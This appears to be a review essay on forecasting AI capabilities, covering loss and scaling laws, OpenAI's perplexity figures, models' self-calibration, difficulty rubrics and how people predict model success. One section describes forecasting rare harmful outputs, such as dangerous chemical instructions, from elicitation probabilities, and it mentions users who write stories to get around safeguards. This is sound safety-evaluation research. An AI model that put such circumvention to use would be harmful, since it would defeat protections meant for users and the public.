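Researchers disagree about how well loss predicts test scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the difficulty of predicting scores to the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. The scoring software compares only the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, and counts the answer as correct if the right option has the highest.

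Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the right option has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, as a scaling law would predict, but the model now picks the wrong option. As a model learns what sort of text fits the context, right and wrong options both become more probable, and the score depends on which ends up more probable.

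Schaeffer and colleagues gave 12 tests to five families of base models and calculated, for each question, the correlation across models between the computing power used in training and the model's score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When the score also took into account the probabilities of the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other tests showed the same pattern.

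Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities of all the options instead of only the highest, did not fix the problem. Fluctuations in the probabilities of the wrong options still affect the score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting those probabilities too, which may be feasible because they also change with computing power.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. The other 61% may still be predictable, since performance may follow a curve instead of a line, but someone with results only from small models may not know which curve to extend.

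Other results are more encouraging. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one group that found performance predictable once loss had fallen below a threshold, and another that found clearer trends after averaging dozens of tests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which a given pretraining loss corresponded to a given level of ability as long as the pretraining data stayed the same, even when the researchers changed the model's size, architecture or tokenizer.

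That condition explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. When Wettig and colleagues filtered a web crawl for educational text, their models predicted ordinary web pages worse but answered test questions better. Loss on a fixed text can therefore mislead when models were trained on different corpora, even though it can rank models trained on the same one. A developer who keeps the corpus fixed can make useful forecasts of average scores, but an outsider comparing two companies' models usually can't tell whether they were trained on the same corpus.

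### OpenAI's loss figures

The dispute became more practical in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed in a post that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and agree on limits based partly on it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports the post's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

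A forecast of when a model will reach a loss of 0.70 depends heavily on which part of the trend one extends. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the first rate and less than five months at the second.

Forecasts therefore depend on why the slope changed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that the change may have been a one-off. On this account, OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then got the benefit of two years of ordinary research all at once. The steep line should then flatten once the company has caught up, but it might stay steep if AI tools have permanently sped up the research. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that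 the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. The blog doubts this, but notes that the held-out sample was small and that a change of tokenizer may have affected the comparison.

These lines plot loss against date, so they are also not scaling laws. Raschka would have liked a version that plots loss against training computation. Without it, one can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, and the two could continue at quite different rates.

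Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we would not know what a model at that loss can do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. In hindsight, 0.76 on that scale was low enough for new mathematics, but nobody could infer that from the number alone.

Pretraining loss is an even weaker guide to what assistants can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses although they came almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and from models that write out their reasoning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.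 OpenAI reports that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so perplexity does not reflect one of the main ways newer assistants get better answers from a similar base model.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the equation

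capability score = a + b × base model's loss + c × release date

The capability score was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two assistants had equally good base models, one released a year later would therefore score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so roughly half of their progress was independent of loss.

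The equation accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores, but these were the scores of the same 19 models that Ivanov used to estimate it. It also uses release date as a proxy for everything that changed over 18 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

The same analysis bears on OpenAI's choice to measure loss on its own code. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly changed the main result, though correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. A model's loss on code is therefore decent evidence of how well it predicts web text in general, and weaker evidence of how well it predicts any one website.

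In principle, loss can also be a very poor guide to a model's quality. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes its loss infinite when such a word occurs, although the model could be extremely capable. Errors on sufficiently rare text add little to the average loss unless, as here, the model gives zero probability to something that occurs.

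### Predicting success on one prompt

Someone about to use a model usually has a particular prompt in mind, and the model's average performance may not help them predict the result. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all complete 62.5% of their journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can decide whether to get in. The last two are unpredictable because their failures follow no simple pattern.

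*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes training a separate predictor to estimate a system's chance of success from a description of the task, if possible before the system runs. The predictor only has to forecast a property of the output, such as whether it is correct or safe, which is much easier than forecasting the output itself. For example, a user who asks for an original speech wants wording they couldn't have predicted, but would still like to know that it won't contain insults.

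A good predictor must get the average right and also distinguish the questions a model is likely to answer correctly from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. A predictor that assigns every question a 60% chance of a correct answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Another predictor assigns 90% to half of the questions and 30% to the other half, and the model's accuracy in each group matches. It is also calibrated, and a user who discards the answers in the second group raises the accuracy of the remaining answers from 60% to 90%, but leaves half of the questions unanswered.

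### A model's estimate of its own answers

A language model can supply such estimates itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied this mainly in Anthropic's base models. They had a model answer a question, put the question and answer into a new prompt that asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". On a range of tasks, the larger models' probabilities helped predict which answers were correct. The estimates improved when the prompt also included several other answers the model had given to the same question. If those answers differ, the prompt contains more evidence that any one of them is a guess.

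This method requires an answer to judge. To get a forecast from the question alone, Kadavath and colleagues trained models further to estimate the probability that they would answer correctly. The models did this well on the kinds of question they had trained on. On new kinds, their estimates still helped somewhat to predict which questions they would get right, but were less well calibrated. When a model gave estimates of 80%, it might actually be right 60% or 95% of the time, and a user would have to test it on some questions of the new kind to find out.

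The estimates also responded sensibly to the prompt, rising when the researchers added a document relevant to the question or a hint towards the solution of a mathematics problem. This is important for a base model because the surrounding text can make the same question easy or hard to answer.

Base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the format was right, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining tends to produce calibration. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but their probabilities were exaggerated rather than uninformative, so raising the temperature largely corrected the problem on several tests. A user who sees only an assistant's text can't apply this correction because it requires the probabilities.

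### Rating what a question demands

A forecaster can also use the question's difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics to rate what a question requires, such as knowledge of a subject or certain kinds of reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to questions from 63 tasks. The researchers compared the ratings with the results of 15 models, most of them post-trained.

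On each scale, a model's success rate tends to fall as the demand rises, and the researchers define its ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. Suppose that the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (ability − demand)))

A model with an ability of 3 would then succeed on 88% of questions at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 12% at level 4. Real questions make several demands at once, so the researchers trained a predictor on all 18 ratings together.

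The ratings gave better forecasts than two kinds of predictor that used the question's text without any ratings, and their advantage was greatest on tasks and tests that were not in the predictors' training data. This is plausible because a text-based predictor may learn that a model does badly on questions that look like a certain exam, which doesn't help with a different exam, while a rating for reasoning can mean the same thing in both.

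The approach has an important gap for base models. Two prompts that ask the same question would get nearly the same difficulty ratings, yet a base model's accuracy can depend heavily on small differences in wording, as in the experiment with "Okay". A forecaster can use the ratings to judge whether a model could answer a question, but with a base model must also predict whether the text is of a kind in which a correct answer would follow. Post-training largely settles this for assistants, so the method's success with them doesn't guarantee that it would work as well on base models.

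### Rare behaviours

Some outputs are so rare that testing will probably miss them. A developer might try 1,000 prompts before release, while users will later send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how bad the worst result will be across many more prompts than were tested. They applied it to assistants and to behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

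The method depends on measuring probabilities instead of waiting for the behaviour to occur. For a specific harmful output, one can calculate its probability after each prompt, even if the answer is one in a billion. The researchers call this the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and look at the prompts with the highest scores. Among these, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. A developer can fit that line to the worst prompts in a small test and extend it.

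Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a million. This tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces the zeros in the denominator of the probability from nine to six, a factor of 1.5. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase reduces the number of zeros by the same factor.

| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
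|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% |

The first two rows come from the test and the other three are the forecast. Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour, and a developer might have concluded that it never happens.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several kinds of undesirable behaviour with up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. However, the additional prompts must be of the same kind as those tested. If the test prompts are ordinary chemistry questions, the forecast does not cover elaborate stories that some users write to get around the safeguards. The forecast also estimates how dangerous the worst prompt is likely to be but does not identify that prompt.

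The calculation doesn't require post-training, so one could also apply it to a base model's rare continuations. For openings like those that Gehman and colleagues tested, it could in principle estimate how many in a million would lead to a particular threat or slur more than half the time. Toxicity in general is harder to forecast, because a text can be toxic in too many ways to add up all their probabilities. Estimating p would then take repeated sampling, which brings back some of the computation that the method is meant to avoid.

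### What people expect

Most users have none of these tools and judge from experience. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. In each, a person saw whether one question was answered correctly, then gave their expectations for a different question. People generalised consistently enough that a language-processing model could predict their expectations.

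Expectations about a language model can be consistent and still be wrong. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted 30 letters far more accurately than 29, which shows that a model can do much worse on one task than on another that is no easier. People naturally expect otherwise, because someone who solves a hard algebra problem can nearly always do simple arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when the stakes were high. For example, suppose a weak model's failures are so obvious that people trust it with only 200 easy questions out of 1,000, and it gets 190 right. A stronger model impresses people enough that they trust it with 900, and it gets 747 right. If each correct answer earns one point and each mistake loses ten, the weak model scores 90 and the strong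 one scores −783. The stronger model is better at the task, but it scores lower because people are worse at predicting which questions it will get right.

These were judgements about correct and incorrect answers, and they may transfer poorly to base models. A base model may give a wrong answer only because the prompt resembled a text that contains wrong answers, and it might get the same problem right in a different prompt. A person who sees the wrong answer would naturally conclude that the model can't do the problem.
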